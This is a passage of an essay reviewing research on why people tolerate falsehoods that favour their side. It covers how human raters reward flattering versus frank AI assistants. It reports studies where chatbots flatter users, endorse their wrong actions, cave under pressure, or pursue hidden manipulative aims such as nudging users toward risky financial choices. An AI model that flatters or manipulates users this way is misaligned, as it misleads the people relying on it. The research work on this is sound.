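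The effects of repetition and imagination seem to need different remedies. Asking people to judge by reason instead of emotion weakened the effect of repetition but did not significantly weaken the effect of imagination. Effron and Helgason suggest that drawing attention to a claim's exact wording might work better against imagination. Printing the official crime statistics beside an answer might help a rater by making it harder to judge the answer only by its gist.

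### Which falsehoods supporters excuse

When people excuse a politician from their own party, they may doubt that the politician said anything false. Galak and Critcher (2022) tried to separate this doubt from leniency in *Who Sees Which Political Falsehoods as More Acceptable and Why*. Their American participants read a realistic newspaper page about Steve Wooley, an invented state politician who was either a Republican or a Democrat. The article quoted a claim he had made, cited evidence that it was false and added that he had not returned the newspaper's calls. Participants then rated, from −3 to +3, how likely the claim was to be true, how likely Wooley was to believe it, and how justifiable it was for him to make it.

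Galak and Critcher analyzed responses from 1,839 people in the first four experiments, which used claims about immigration, the minimum wage and school vouchers. People were more likely to think that a claim was true, and that Wooley believed it, when he belonged to their own party. Galak and Critcher adjusted for these two answers statistically, in effect comparing supporters and opponents who agreed on whether the claim was false and whether Wooley knew it. Supporters still found the claim more justifiable. The same was true of policy claims about gun control and affirmative action in two further experiments with 746 people.

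| Topics of the false claims | Wooley's party | Rating by his own side | Rating by the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, minimum wage, school vouchers | Republican | −0.13 | −0.94 |
| Immigration, minimum wage, school vouchers | Democratic | −0.22 | −0.75 |
| Gun control, affirmative action | Republican | −0.22 | −1.45 |
| Gun control, affirmative action | Democratic | −0.92 | −1.38 |

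Even Wooley's own side rated the claims slightly below zero, meaning they found them somewhat unjustifiable. Without the adjustment, their ratings were close to neutral. Galak and Critcher conclude that partisans held back from condemning their own politicians but did not endorse the falsehoods.

The adjustment may not fully account for doubt about the fact-check. One question is a rough measure of belief, and someone who calls a claim "probably false" may still half believe it. Galak and Critcher therefore looked separately at people who thought the claim was false and that Wooley probably knew it. These people also favoured their own side, but they were only 692 of the 4,925 who judged a policy claim, so most participants did not clearly think they were judging a lie.

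Supporters did not excuse every falsehood. In the experiments on gun control and affirmative action, some participants read that Wooley had invented a detail about his past to suggest a personal connection to the issue. Participants on his side of the issue judged this about as harshly as those on the other side did.

In another experiment, some of the 3,781 participants read a false claim about guns and crime. Others read that Wooley had posted a false message on the afternoon of an election. The message said that lines at polling places in an area that favoured the other party were four hours long, and that anyone not already in line would not get to vote. The partisan gap was less than half as large for this message as for the claim about guns. In a related experiment, supporters also tended to deny that Wooley had meant to keep anyone from voting.

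### Cheering for one's side

Some people may answer political surveys to cheer for their side rather than to report what they think. *Intuitive theories of truth* (2026) notes that people decide whether to call a statement true partly for reasons other than accuracy. A participant who says that Wooley's claim about guns was justified may likewise only mean "I support gun rights".

Galak and Critcher's results count against the simplest version of this objection, that participants were cheering for their party. Participants excused their politician's policy claims more readily than his invented memories, but if they had been cheering for the party, they should have excused both equally. They may still have been cheering for the policy, which would produce much the same pattern as real leniency.

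Psychologists treat answers chosen to express an attitude as measurement error, but these answers matter in AI training because they still affect what the AI learns. A rater who picks a false crime figure to express a low opinion of the government makes the AI more likely to give similar answers.

### Loyalty to a side

Galak and Critcher believe people are responding to loyalty. In an experiment, they asked 713 people how much Democrats and how much Republicans could trust Wooley after he made a false claim about the minimum wage. Participants from both parties agreed his own party could trust him more. Those who saw a large difference in trust were much more lenient when he was on their side, while those who saw little difference showed no significant bias.

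The more participants thought that their own side in particular could trust Wooley, the more they also expected him to do good deeds outside politics, such as returning a lost item or helping a stranger. People evidently took loyalty to their side as a sign of good character in general.

Partisans' leniency did not seem to depend on whether a falsehood would help their side win. In a supplementary experiment, Galak and Critcher found no support for the idea that people excuse policy falsehoods because the falsehoods help to pass laws or win elections. Partisans were also just as lenient about the message on voting lines when it became visible only after the election and could no longer influence anyone. A rater might therefore favour a falsehood that supports their side even though one answer, read by one user, will do little to help that side.

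Loyalty and falsehood are hard to separate in these experiments because the same statement expresses both. In their last experiment, with 1,090 people, Galak and Critcher varied whether Wooley told the truth but kept his position the same. As a Democrat, he always supported gun control. In one version he falsely said that research links gun ownership to more crime, and in the other he correctly said that it doesn't. As a Republican, he always supported gun rights, and the versions were otherwise similar.

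The falsehood made Wooley seem slightly more loyal. The gap between how much his own party and the other party could trust him rose from 1.29 to 1.59 points. But he seemed less trustworthy overall, scoring 7.64 out of 14 compared with 9.08 when he told the truth. Participants also expected the untruthful Wooley to behave worse in everyday life. Galak and Critcher measured this by taking participants' estimates of the percentage chance that he would do good things and subtracting their estimates for bad things. Their regression implies that the falsehood lowered this score by about 14 points among typical opponents and about 7 among typical supporters.

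Wooley's own side punished him less for the falsehood, but he would still have done better with them by telling the truth. This is the most informative result for AI training because the true and false statements supported the same policy. If raters judge the same way, most of them would prefer an answer that gives the correct crime figure and still takes their concerns about crime seriously. The experiment only partly matches the raters' task, because each participant saw only one version and rated Wooley's character rather than his statement.

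### Moral conviction and "larger truths"

In 2012, the performer Mike Daisey described terrible conditions he said he had seen at a Chinese factory that made Apple products. Producers of the radio show that broadcast his monologue later discovered that he had invented several details. Daisey defended himself by saying that his account made people care about the workers.

The case inspired an experiment by the psychologists Allison Mueller and Linda Skitka, which they describe in Science Trends' *Transgressive Advocacy*. They asked people whether they supported federal funding for Planned Parenthood, an organisation that provides reproductive health services including abortion, and how strongly they saw this as a moral issue. Participants then read a monologue in favour of the funding, supposedly from public radio. Mueller and Skitka told a randomly chosen half that fact-checkers had found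 the monologue true, and told the rest that fact-checkers had found it false.

All groups valued honesty, but people who supported the funding out of moral conviction were more accepting of the speaker than other supporters were. Opponents condemned the speaker even when the monologue was supposedly true. In the University of Illinois at Chicago's *Study examines tolerance of political lies for shared views*, Mueller suggests that supporters saw the lies as an acceptable and perhaps necessary means to a moral end.

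This is again evidence of tolerance, because moral conviction made people more favourable to the speaker whether the monologue was true or false, and they still gave credit for honesty. The experiment also suggests that raters could penalise a true answer because it helps a cause they oppose. They might mark down an assistant for correctly reporting that crime has fallen, which would train it away from the truth just as rewarding the false figure would. Every participant read a monologue for the same cause, so the results do not show whether people with strong convictions on the other side would be equally forgiving.

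In research published in 2024, Minjae Kim, Ethan Poskanzer and colleagues found a similar attitude toward real politicians when they asked voters about false statements by Trump, Joe Biden and the Florida governor Ron DeSantis. Many voters justified such statements on moral grounds and distinguished between what is factual and what is true, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Voters view facts as flexible when it comes to political misinformation* (2025).

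In *Why voters often defend political misinformation* (Honolulu Civil Beat, 2024), researchers report that some of Trump's supporters recognised that his claims about fraud in the 2020 election had no basis in objective evidence. They were still more likely to see the claims as important for American priorities, for example because they believed the political system was stacked against them. The researchers see the same logic in reactions to Biden's inaccurate suggestion that vaccinated people could not spread Covid-19.

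Kim and colleagues call this partisan moral flexibility. It resembles Effron's idea of gist but goes further, because these voters not only excused the false statement but also saw some value in it. But they may have valued only its message, and a true statement about why people distrust elections might have pleased them just as much.

### When a lie makes a politician seem more authentic

People sometimes judge a liar more favorably than an honest speaker. In *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue*, Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2018) tried to explain why many voters saw Trump as authentic even though they knew he said false things. In their survey after the 2016 election, most of his supporters did not believe his claim that the Chinese had invented the concept of climate change. One of the researchers said on a Rice Business podcast that Trump's voters saw him as authentic but not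 as sincere or warm.

Hahl and colleagues distinguish two kinds of lies. A special-access lie is about something that others cannot easily check, such as a private affair. A common-knowledge lie is one that everyone can see is false, like Trump's claim about the size of his electoral victory. They argue that a common-knowledge lie openly breaks the norm against lying. Voters who think the political establishment has betrayed them may admire this, because a politician willing to be condemned by the establishment seems firmly committed to their side.

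Two online experiments with 824 participants in total tested the idea, using an invented college election about a ban on alcohol. A sham personality test randomly assigned each participant to the same "type" as one of the two candidates. Some participants read that student politics was working well. Others read either that the candidate from the established group served his own interests or that the college administration was favouring newcomers. The candidate who opposed the ban either truthfully criticised the research behind it or lied about that research and made a misogynistic remark.

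Participants saw the liar as authentic only if they shared the liar's type and had reason to think the system was unfair. In the experiment with the self-serving incumbent, both men and women in this group rated the liar as more authentic than the honest version of the same candidate, as Scientific American reported.

This is evidence of a positive reward. The participants were probably not just cheering for their side, because they had joined it only minutes earlier. But the lie always came with a misogynistic remark, so either one could have made the candidate seem like a rebel. People can also find someone authentic without wanting to rely on what that person says.

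A common-knowledge lie may not be deception as defined here, because the speaker isn't trying to make anyone believe it. The assistant's crime figure is different because the user who asked the question may not know it is false, even if a rater who has seen the official statistics does.

### When the speaker has no party

An AI assistant doesn't belong to a party, so some of these reasons for leniency should be weaker. It cannot risk its career for a cause or give up its place in the establishment, as the lying candidate seemed to do. It might still seem loyal if it regularly took the user's side. But the partisan would probably stop seeing it as an ally if he learned it tells the other party's supporters that crime has fallen.

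In one of their first experiments, Galak and Critcher told half of the participants that Wooley was an ordinary citizen, and the partisan bias was about the same in both groups. This suggests that leniency doesn't depend on political office. But the citizen was still a Democrat or a Republican, so the result doesn't show that people would be lenient toward a speaker without a side.

Other reasons for leniency concern the claim or the cause, so they can apply whoever is speaking. A rater can believe the gist of the false crime figure, imagine that it might come true, or have heard it so often that it no longer causes anger. In the experiments on repetition, participants became more lenient toward news headlines, with no politician to be loyal to. Moral conviction could also influence a rater who has no feelings about the assistant.

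People may also assume that an assistant means well. Neuroscience News' *Intentions Matter* describes research in which people's judgment of whether a claim was true depended on whether they thought the source was trying to inform or deceive, even when they knew whether the claim was accurate. Someone who assumes that an assistant only tries to inform may treat the false crime figure as an honest mistake.

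Voters choose a politician partly to fight for them, and may accept some dishonesty from one who does, but users often consult an assistant because they want to know something. The loss of general trust that Galak and Critcher measured would therefore probably hurt an assistant more than a politician. However, participants knew about Wooley's falsehood because a newspaper had exposed it, and a user whose assistant tells them a falsehood that suits their views usually gets no such warning.

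These studies provide much more evidence that people tolerate falsehoods that favor their side than that they prefer them to the truth. Tolerance can still affect training when the answer with the false figure is otherwise better.

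## Experiments with flattering and frank assistants

In most vignette experiments, people judge liars they have only read about, whereas an assistant's users rate answers to their own questions, often without being able to check them. Several experiments from 2026 put people in roughly the users' position, giving some a flattering assistant and others a frank one.

### What people say they want

When people describe their ideal AI assistant, they mention truthfulness more than anything else. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed answers to the PRISM survey from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. The survey asked people to imagine giving an AI model its core principles and to describe them in two to five sentences. Truthfulness appeared in 49 percent of the answers, followed by kindness and friendliness in 23 percent, and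 usefulness and politeness in 22 percent each.

The respondents wrote down whatever came to mind, so those who left out truthfulness may have taken it for granted. They also had different ideas of truth. Some wanted sources or expert consensus, while others wanted unpopular views that they thought "political correctness" was hiding. A partisan could sincerely ask for truth in this sense and expect it to match his own views.

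A few respondents asked for something false. One wrote that AI has no feelings but that "a false compassion would go a long way". Another wanted the AI to "create the illusion that it can empathize". Both wanted something like a benevolent lie about the assistant's feelings, although a person who asks for an illusion isn't really fooled by it. Neither respondent asked the assistant to call a bad plan good. Other respondents wanted the truth even if it hurts.

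Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 of the conversations that PRISM participants had with AI models. Twelve responses contained factual claims, and nine of those responses had at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most errors. Most errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors, so users could easily have missed them. But one person who asked about the safety of Covid vaccines considered the correct answers propaganda. Fifty conversations are too few to show how often this happens, but they illustrate how people who want the truth can still choose false answers.

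### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the main character in one of four conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum whose members vote on who is in the wrong. The forum had voted against this character, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had taken the character's side. Participants read either a flattering reply that endorsed the character's actions or a frank reply that agreed with the forum.

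In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an assistant that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. The flattering version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do.

The table shows how much the flattering reply changed people's answers compared with the frank one, in points on a seven-point scale.

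| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, supposed author varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

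People also trusted the flattering assistant more, rating its competence and integrity 6 to 9 percent higher. The advice affected their letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those given frank advice, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those given flattering advice.

The experiment on tone makes it unlikely that participants liked the endorsing replies only for their pleasant manner. Cheng and colleagues wrote half of the replies in a warm, human-like style and half in a neutral, machine-like one. Style had no significant effect on rated quality, but endorsement raised it. If the baker reacted the same way, she would rate a dry "your plan is strong" higher than a warm warning about the rent.

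In the other experiment with imagined conflicts, the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written the advice. These participants rated it more highly, but endorsement improved ratings whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the advice.

These results don't show that people knowingly rewarded a falsehood. Nobody told them how the forum had voted, and they often described the flattering assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The verdict that someone was in the right is also a moral opinion, not a fact they could look up. In the live chats, that verdict may sometimes have been correct, since Cheng and colleagues say in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts.

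Someone in the middle of a quarrel can still apologise, so the truth is useful to them. In Levine's vignettes, most observers thought it wrong to tell a comforting lie in such cases. But Cheng's participants rated the comforting answer higher, probably because they thought it was good advice.

The results may also apply to raters. People who imagined someone else's conflict rewarded endorsement at least as much as people who discussed their own, so a rater with no part in a quarrel might favour flattery too. However, the researchers asked those who imagined a conflict to answer from the character's point of view, and a rater who reads the same conflict as an outsider might side with the forum.

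### A penalty for frankness

People may have rated endorsement higher because they were rewarding flattery or because they were penalising criticism. The experiments can't separate these explanations because they included no neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as endorsement. The difference matters for training because an assistant can keep gaining approval by flattering people more if they reward flattery, but gains nothing more once it has stopped criticising if they only penalise criticism.

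Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, added an ordinary assistant to the comparison. They created four versions, or personas, of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, mostly by giving it different instructions:

- The frank persona had to judge claims on their merits, point out problems and hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to reconsider. It also had to remain respectful.
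- The default persona had no special instructions.
- The mildly flattering persona had to look for reasons why the user might be right, and to disagree only very gently.
- The very flattering persona had to agree with the user even at the expense of accuracy.

Naveed and Fain first tested the personas on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, with a simulated user who kept pushing for a different answer. They then had 200 people each talk to one persona about three policy proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants rated their persona on five-point scales. The last two columns of the table show how much higher each persona scored than the frank one, after statistical adjustment.

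| Persona | Correct answers under pressure | Test replies that validated the user | Respect, compared with frank | Satisfaction, compared with frank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 81.9% | 50% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | 78% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | 94% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Very flattering | 8.7% | 94% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The flattering personas did badly under pressure because they gave in, not because they knew less. On exam questions from another test, where no user pushed for an answer, all four personas scored between 53 and 55 percent.

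Participants found the frank persona less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. It averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the very flattering persona. They also trusted it less than the default persona (3.73 against 4.26). But neither flattering persona did significantly better than the default on any of these ratings, so participants seem to have penalized friction more than they rewarded added flattery. The frank persona also seems to have made people doubt themselves more often. They ended 14 percent of their discussions with it less confident in their opinion, compared with 4 percent for the default.

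However, the default persona validated the user in 78 percent of test replies, so people who talked to it were probably already getting a good deal of flattery. They also rated it highly, with an average satisfaction of 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. With only about 50 people per persona, the study could easily have missed a small increase in ratings from extra flattery.

Naveed and Fain stress that participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. The accuracy scores come from factual questions that participants never saw, and the policy proposals they discussed have no correct answer. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the persona that was most accurate on the factual questions, but this doesn't mean they disliked it for being accurate. The instructions also changed how much each persona agreed and how it spoke, so participants may have respected the frank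 persona somewhat less because of its manner.

Frankness also brought little visible benefit for users to reward. In a second study, 198 people drafted emails and revised them with feedback from one of the personas. Those who used the frank persona added about 15 words on average, compared with about 9 for the default. But their final emails scored no better when an AI model graded them with the persona hidden.

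### Choosing the assistant that understands

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to discuss a personal situation briefly with a flattering assistant, a neutral one, and one that challenged their views. Because models flatter by default, the researchers made the neutral assistant by having a model edit validating language out of each reply. All three assistants had the same instructions on tone, and participants knew them only as Models A, B and C. Participants then chose the one they would most like to continue talking to.

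A majority, 54.6 percent, chose the flattering assistant, when only a third would have done so by chance. If people only wanted to avoid criticism, they should have chosen the neutral assistant about as often, so affirmation itself seems to earn some approval. This is compatible with Naveed and Fain's results if a small amount of affirmation brings most of the benefit, because their default persona already provided that much.

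People who chose the flattering assistant were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said its advice was the most objective. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the flattering assistant scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and recognition, but about the same for information. Users may enjoy being affirmed without thinking they are getting better information, and perhaps without considering whether they deserve the affirmation.

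People preferred the flattering assistant largely because it made them feel understood, which differs from what people say they want. In a survey of 228 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, respondents valued emotional support and validation much more from people close to them than from an AI system.

The appeal of flattery lasted throughout a three-week study with 1,364 people, in which most participants had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant. The study used topics on which flattery could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. People with the flattering assistant consistently found the conversations more helpful than the others did, and felt better understood as the weeks went by. They also became less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral assistant were (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

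In the vignette about the two cooks, by contrast, most people chose the honest taster for themselves. But they had read which taster lied to whom, while the people who compared Models A, B and C had to work out whether any of the three was misleading them.

### When flattery becomes obvious

Flattery can also go too far. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people a series of conflicts, each followed by an AI reply. Half of the participants read about personal conflicts and half about conflicts at work. The replies came in five levels of validation:

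| Level | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| Critical | Questions or criticises the user's view |
| Neutral | Takes no clear side |
| Affirmative | Politely supports the user to a limited extent |
| Sycophantic | Sides with the user and praises them |
| Hyper-sycophantic | Fully endorses and glorifies the user |

Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical level to the neutral or affirmative one, then fell at the two highest levels. The fall was clearest for conflicts at work. Perceived warmth mostly followed the same pattern, but in conflicts about personal relationships it rose again at the most extreme level.

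This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattery increased trust. Part of the explanation is how much flattery the replies contained. Cheng and colleagues compared only endorsement with disapproval, and a comparison of two levels cannot reveal a peak between them. Yu and Rau also found that critical replies did worse than moderately supportive ones, and the most extreme replies in their study probably went well beyond what a commercial assistant normally writes.

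The kind of task also affects how people respond to flattery. Cheng et al. and Ibrahim et al. studied personal matters, where people may value support more than analysis. A bakery plan is closer to a work problem, so extravagant praise might make the baker suspicious, even if she would welcome it after a fight with her sister.

The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Yu and Rau asked about trust and competence, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked which assistant people wanted to continue talking to. A person can doubt a flattering assistant's judgment and still enjoy talking to it. This can't fully explain the conflict, though, because Cheng and colleagues also measured trust.

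The studies also differed in how easily people could notice the flattery. Yu and Rau's participants saw several replies, which made comparison easier. After each reply, they answered questions such as whether the assistant was "just telling me what I wanted to hear". These questions may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users. Cheng's participants dealt with a single adviser, and many took its flattery for an objective opinion. Flattery may therefore win approval mainly when people mistake it for honest judgment.

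If so, training on approval would favour moderate flattery over gushing praise. An assistant that tells the baker she has "a solid plan with real potential" may get more approval than one that calls her a genius. The moderate flattery is also more dangerous for her, because she is more likely to believe it and sign the lease.

### Ratings after the truth comes out

Participants in these experiments rated AI assistants or chose between them, so the studies meet one of the two conditions for a direct test. They don't meet the second, because nobody told participants that an answer was false before they judged it. Much of the flattery was also opinion, which is hard to call false.

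Studies of warning labels come somewhat closer to testing how people respond to flattery they know is insincere. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels on a flattering chatbot changed how people saw it but not how much it influenced them. The participants still didn't know that the chatbot's judgment of them was insincere. They learned only after giving their ratings that the researchers had assigned its flattering stance.

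In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did tell people when an answer was false. In their first experiment, 123 students answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right for some students, right half the time for others, and always wrong for the rest. The students saw the correct answer after each conversation.

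At the end, the students rated how likely they would be to follow the adviser's advice in a real situation. The adviser that had always been wrong scored 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the one that had always been right. Students also found the always-wrong adviser less likeable. But the adviser that had been wrong half of the time scored 3.9, only slightly below the one that had always been right, even though the students knew about its falsehoods.

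In experiments where people did not see the correct answers, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the one that had always been right.

Some of the false answers should have been welcome, because the adviser that was always wrong supported two answers that the student had confidently got wrong. It also argued against two that the student had got right. But the students rated the adviser only once, at the end, so it's unclear whether they minded the welcome falsehoods less.

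The students also could not tell whether the adviser had deceived them. Those whose adviser was always wrong thought it about equally likely that it had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). They may therefore have given it low ratings for being inaccurate, whatever the cause.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test in which people rate an answer, learn that it was deceptive and rate it again. In its experiment, 488 people sought advice from an AI agent with a hidden harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. Some participants saw notices during the conversation that identified the agent's manipulative tactics and hidden aims. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the agent's aim than those of a control group that saw none. They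 also rated the advice as more biased, and the agent as less ethical and less reliable.

These lower ratings are weak evidence of how people would rate benevolent lies, because the notices revealed a harmful aim. People may have rated the agent lower because it was working against them, much as participants in Levine and Schweitzer's games condemned selfish liars.

After everyone had rated the advice, Smith and colleagues told them about the manipulation and the hidden aim, and asked them to rate the same advice again. The same procedure could test benevolent lies, where the hidden aim is kind. A researcher could let the baker rate the praise, then show her that the assistant had judged her plan weak and only wanted to encourage her, and ask her to rate the praise again. The difference between her two ratings would show how much of her approval depended on believing the praise.

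## Experiments with political answers from AI

The flattering assistants in the previous experiments mostly took sides in private matters, such as a quarrel between friends. Political questions also involve the kind of loyalty that leads people to excuse a politician's falsehoods. Most research on political answers from AI has tested opinions, and only a few experiments have tested facts.

### Answers that take a side

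In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 disputed issues, such as abortion, gun control and carbon taxes. They took the questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heavily loaded. Each participant stated a position on four of the issues, then read and rated one answer on each. Participants did not know which model had written an answer or what instructions the model had. Because they had not written the questions, they were in the position of raters rather than users.

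OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote one-sided answers, which argued for or against a policy, and balanced answers, which gave each side a short paragraph and then acknowledged the trade-offs. Five models wrote default answers without any instructions about sides. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted these ratings into a score from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), with 0.5 for neither.

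| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On average, answers that argued for people's own side scored only 0.06 points higher than balanced answers, while answers that argued for the other side scored 0.21 points lower. Naveed and Fain's participants likewise penalized the frank assistant but did not significantly reward the flattering ones. Ratings like these would train an assistant to avoid contradicting people more than to argue for their side.

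The small advantage for answers that took the participant's side was fairly consistent, however. Conservatives rated the conservative argument highest on 85 percent of the issues, and liberals rated the liberal argument highest on 70 percent. This consistency matters if training uses only which answer won, because a narrow win then counts as much as a large one. But participants saw only one answer per issue, so the experiment did not measure how often someone would pick the one-sided answer when shown it alongside another.

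On some issues, balanced answers lowered approval much more. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent on abortion when the answer was balanced instead of conservative, and liberals' approval fell by 14 percent on moving police funding to social services when it was balanced instead of liberal. Stray and colleagues think these people objected to the other side being included at all. One participant responded to a balanced answer by writing, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." Approval may also have fallen because a balanced answer of the same length has less room for the reader's own arguments.

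### Approval, fairness and accuracy

Participants also said whether each answer was fair, was biased against their view, included their view and summarised the issue well. They then said whether they trusted the AI and would use it again. Replies to all seven questions tended to rise and fall together. Stray and colleagues compare this to research on news, in which people's ratings of accuracy, fairness, honesty and completeness also move together. They conclude that their questions mostly measure a single attitude, which they describe as approval motivated by ideology.

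If they are right, a company cannot easily separate truth from popularity by adding a question about accuracy to its rating form, because raters who like an answer may also rate it as accurate. The correlations may be somewhat inflated, though, because participants answered the questions about each answer on the same screen.

The averages complicate this conclusion. When an answer changed from supporting people's side to being balanced, their approval of it fell by about 8 percent, but their agreement that it was fair fell by 2 percent or less. People can evidently like an answer less without considering it less fair.

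People who agreed with a one-sided answer also considered it at least as fair as a balanced one, even though GPT-5.4 had instructions to state the arguments for their side as facts, without attributing them to supporters of the policy.

Participants' written comments show a similar pattern. The researchers had an AI model sort the comments of people who had liked an answer. It found praise for factual accuracy in 26 percent of comments on one-sided answers and 13 percent of those on balanced ones. For praise of the answer's agreement with the participant's view, the figures were 36 and 10 percent. Agreement may therefore make an answer look more factual, but one-sided answers also contain more flat assertions, which may give readers more facts to praise.

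These experiments do not show that people like falsehoods. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and avoided questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Someone who prefers an argument for gun rights to a balanced answer likes being agreed with, but might still reject a false statistic about guns.

The researchers acknowledge that approval is not the same as truth. They suspect that answers written to win approval from both sides would also tend to be accurate, because people object to misleading arguments from their opponents, but they leave this for future research. The idea seems plausible for a false crime figure, which supporters of the governing party would quickly challenge. But a true figure can also annoy one side, so an assistant that vaguely said the statistics were disputed might win more equal approval than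 one that correctly reported a fall in crime.

### When people prefer neutral answers

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, an article from Stanford's business school (Harrison, 2025), describes a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge how slanted the answers were. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats also saw a slant in the models of seven of the eight companies.

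Democrats could therefore notice a slant that favoured their own side. This suggests that partisans don't always mistake answers they agree with for impartial ones, although the Democrats may have noticed only the more obvious cases.

The researchers then told the models to take a neutral stance. People found these answers less biased and better, trusted them more, and were more willing to consider using the model. For example, a Google model's neutral answer about the death penalty included strong arguments on both sides and the fact that American states disagree.

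Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that, in a later round of the research, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers judged unslanted much higher in quality than answers slanted towards either party. Partisans rated answers that favoured their own party higher than other people did, but still below the unslanted ones.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), which compares human judgments with simulated ones, reports the same order for news headlines. The human participants rated politically neutral headlines as the most accurate, then headlines that suited their own side, then headlines that suited the other side.

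These results seem to conflict with those of Stray and colleagues, whose participants preferred one-sided answers by a small margin. However, Stray and colleagues knew which answers were one-sided because they had requested them, while Hall classified answers by how slanted people thought they were. An answer can seem unslanted to people because they agree with it, so some of the apparent preference for neutrality could be an unrecognised preference for answers they agreed with. The studies also asked different questions, which could matter because people may approve of an answer for supporting their cause and still give a higher quality rating to one that covers more of the debate.

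A preference for neutrality wouldn't guarantee truth because, as Hall warns in a remark Harrison quotes, what users consider neutral may not be factually correct. Hall gives an example in *AI's Political Architecture*. In February 2024, somebody asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Gemini called both bad and left it to the individual to decide which was worse.

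### Chatbots that agree or disagree about politics

People find it harder to notice that a chatbot favours them when they talk to it than when they read a single answer. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues report three experiments in which 3,285 people briefly discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with chatbots. Some chatbots affirmed the participants' views and others questioned them. People preferred the chatbots that agreed with them and chose to talk to them. They also considered those chatbots unbiased and the ones that disagreed with them highly biased.

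The third experiment, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, varied agreement and information separately. Its 1,183 participants talked to versions of GPT-5, Claude or Gemini that agreed or disagreed with them. Some supplied facts about the topic, while others only validated or disputed what the person said.

People became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes mainly because of the one-sided facts, but they enjoyed the agreeable chatbots mainly because of the validation. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in how often their four personas changed people's minds about policy, perhaps because their study was much smaller.

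A one-sided selection of facts can be deceptive, but Rathje and colleagues told the chatbots which stance to take, so their experiments don't show that a chatbot would mislead anyone without such instructions. They suggest that people can approve of a one-sided answer without noticing its bias. A partisan might enjoy hearing that he is right to worry about crime, while the selected figures make him more certain that it is rising.

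If people's enjoyment comes mostly from validation, an assistant might lose little approval by taking the partisan's concern seriously and still giving him the correct figure. However, the validating chatbots agreed with people's views, and nobody tested whether validation would make an unwelcome fact equally enjoyable.

### Belief in welcome facts

Even raters who try to reward accuracy may favour falsehoods that fit their views, because they believe them. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) reports an experiment that isolated this bias among about 1,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk. Participants answered each factual question with a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then saw a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their number, and judged whether the message came from a source that was always right or one that was always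 wrong.

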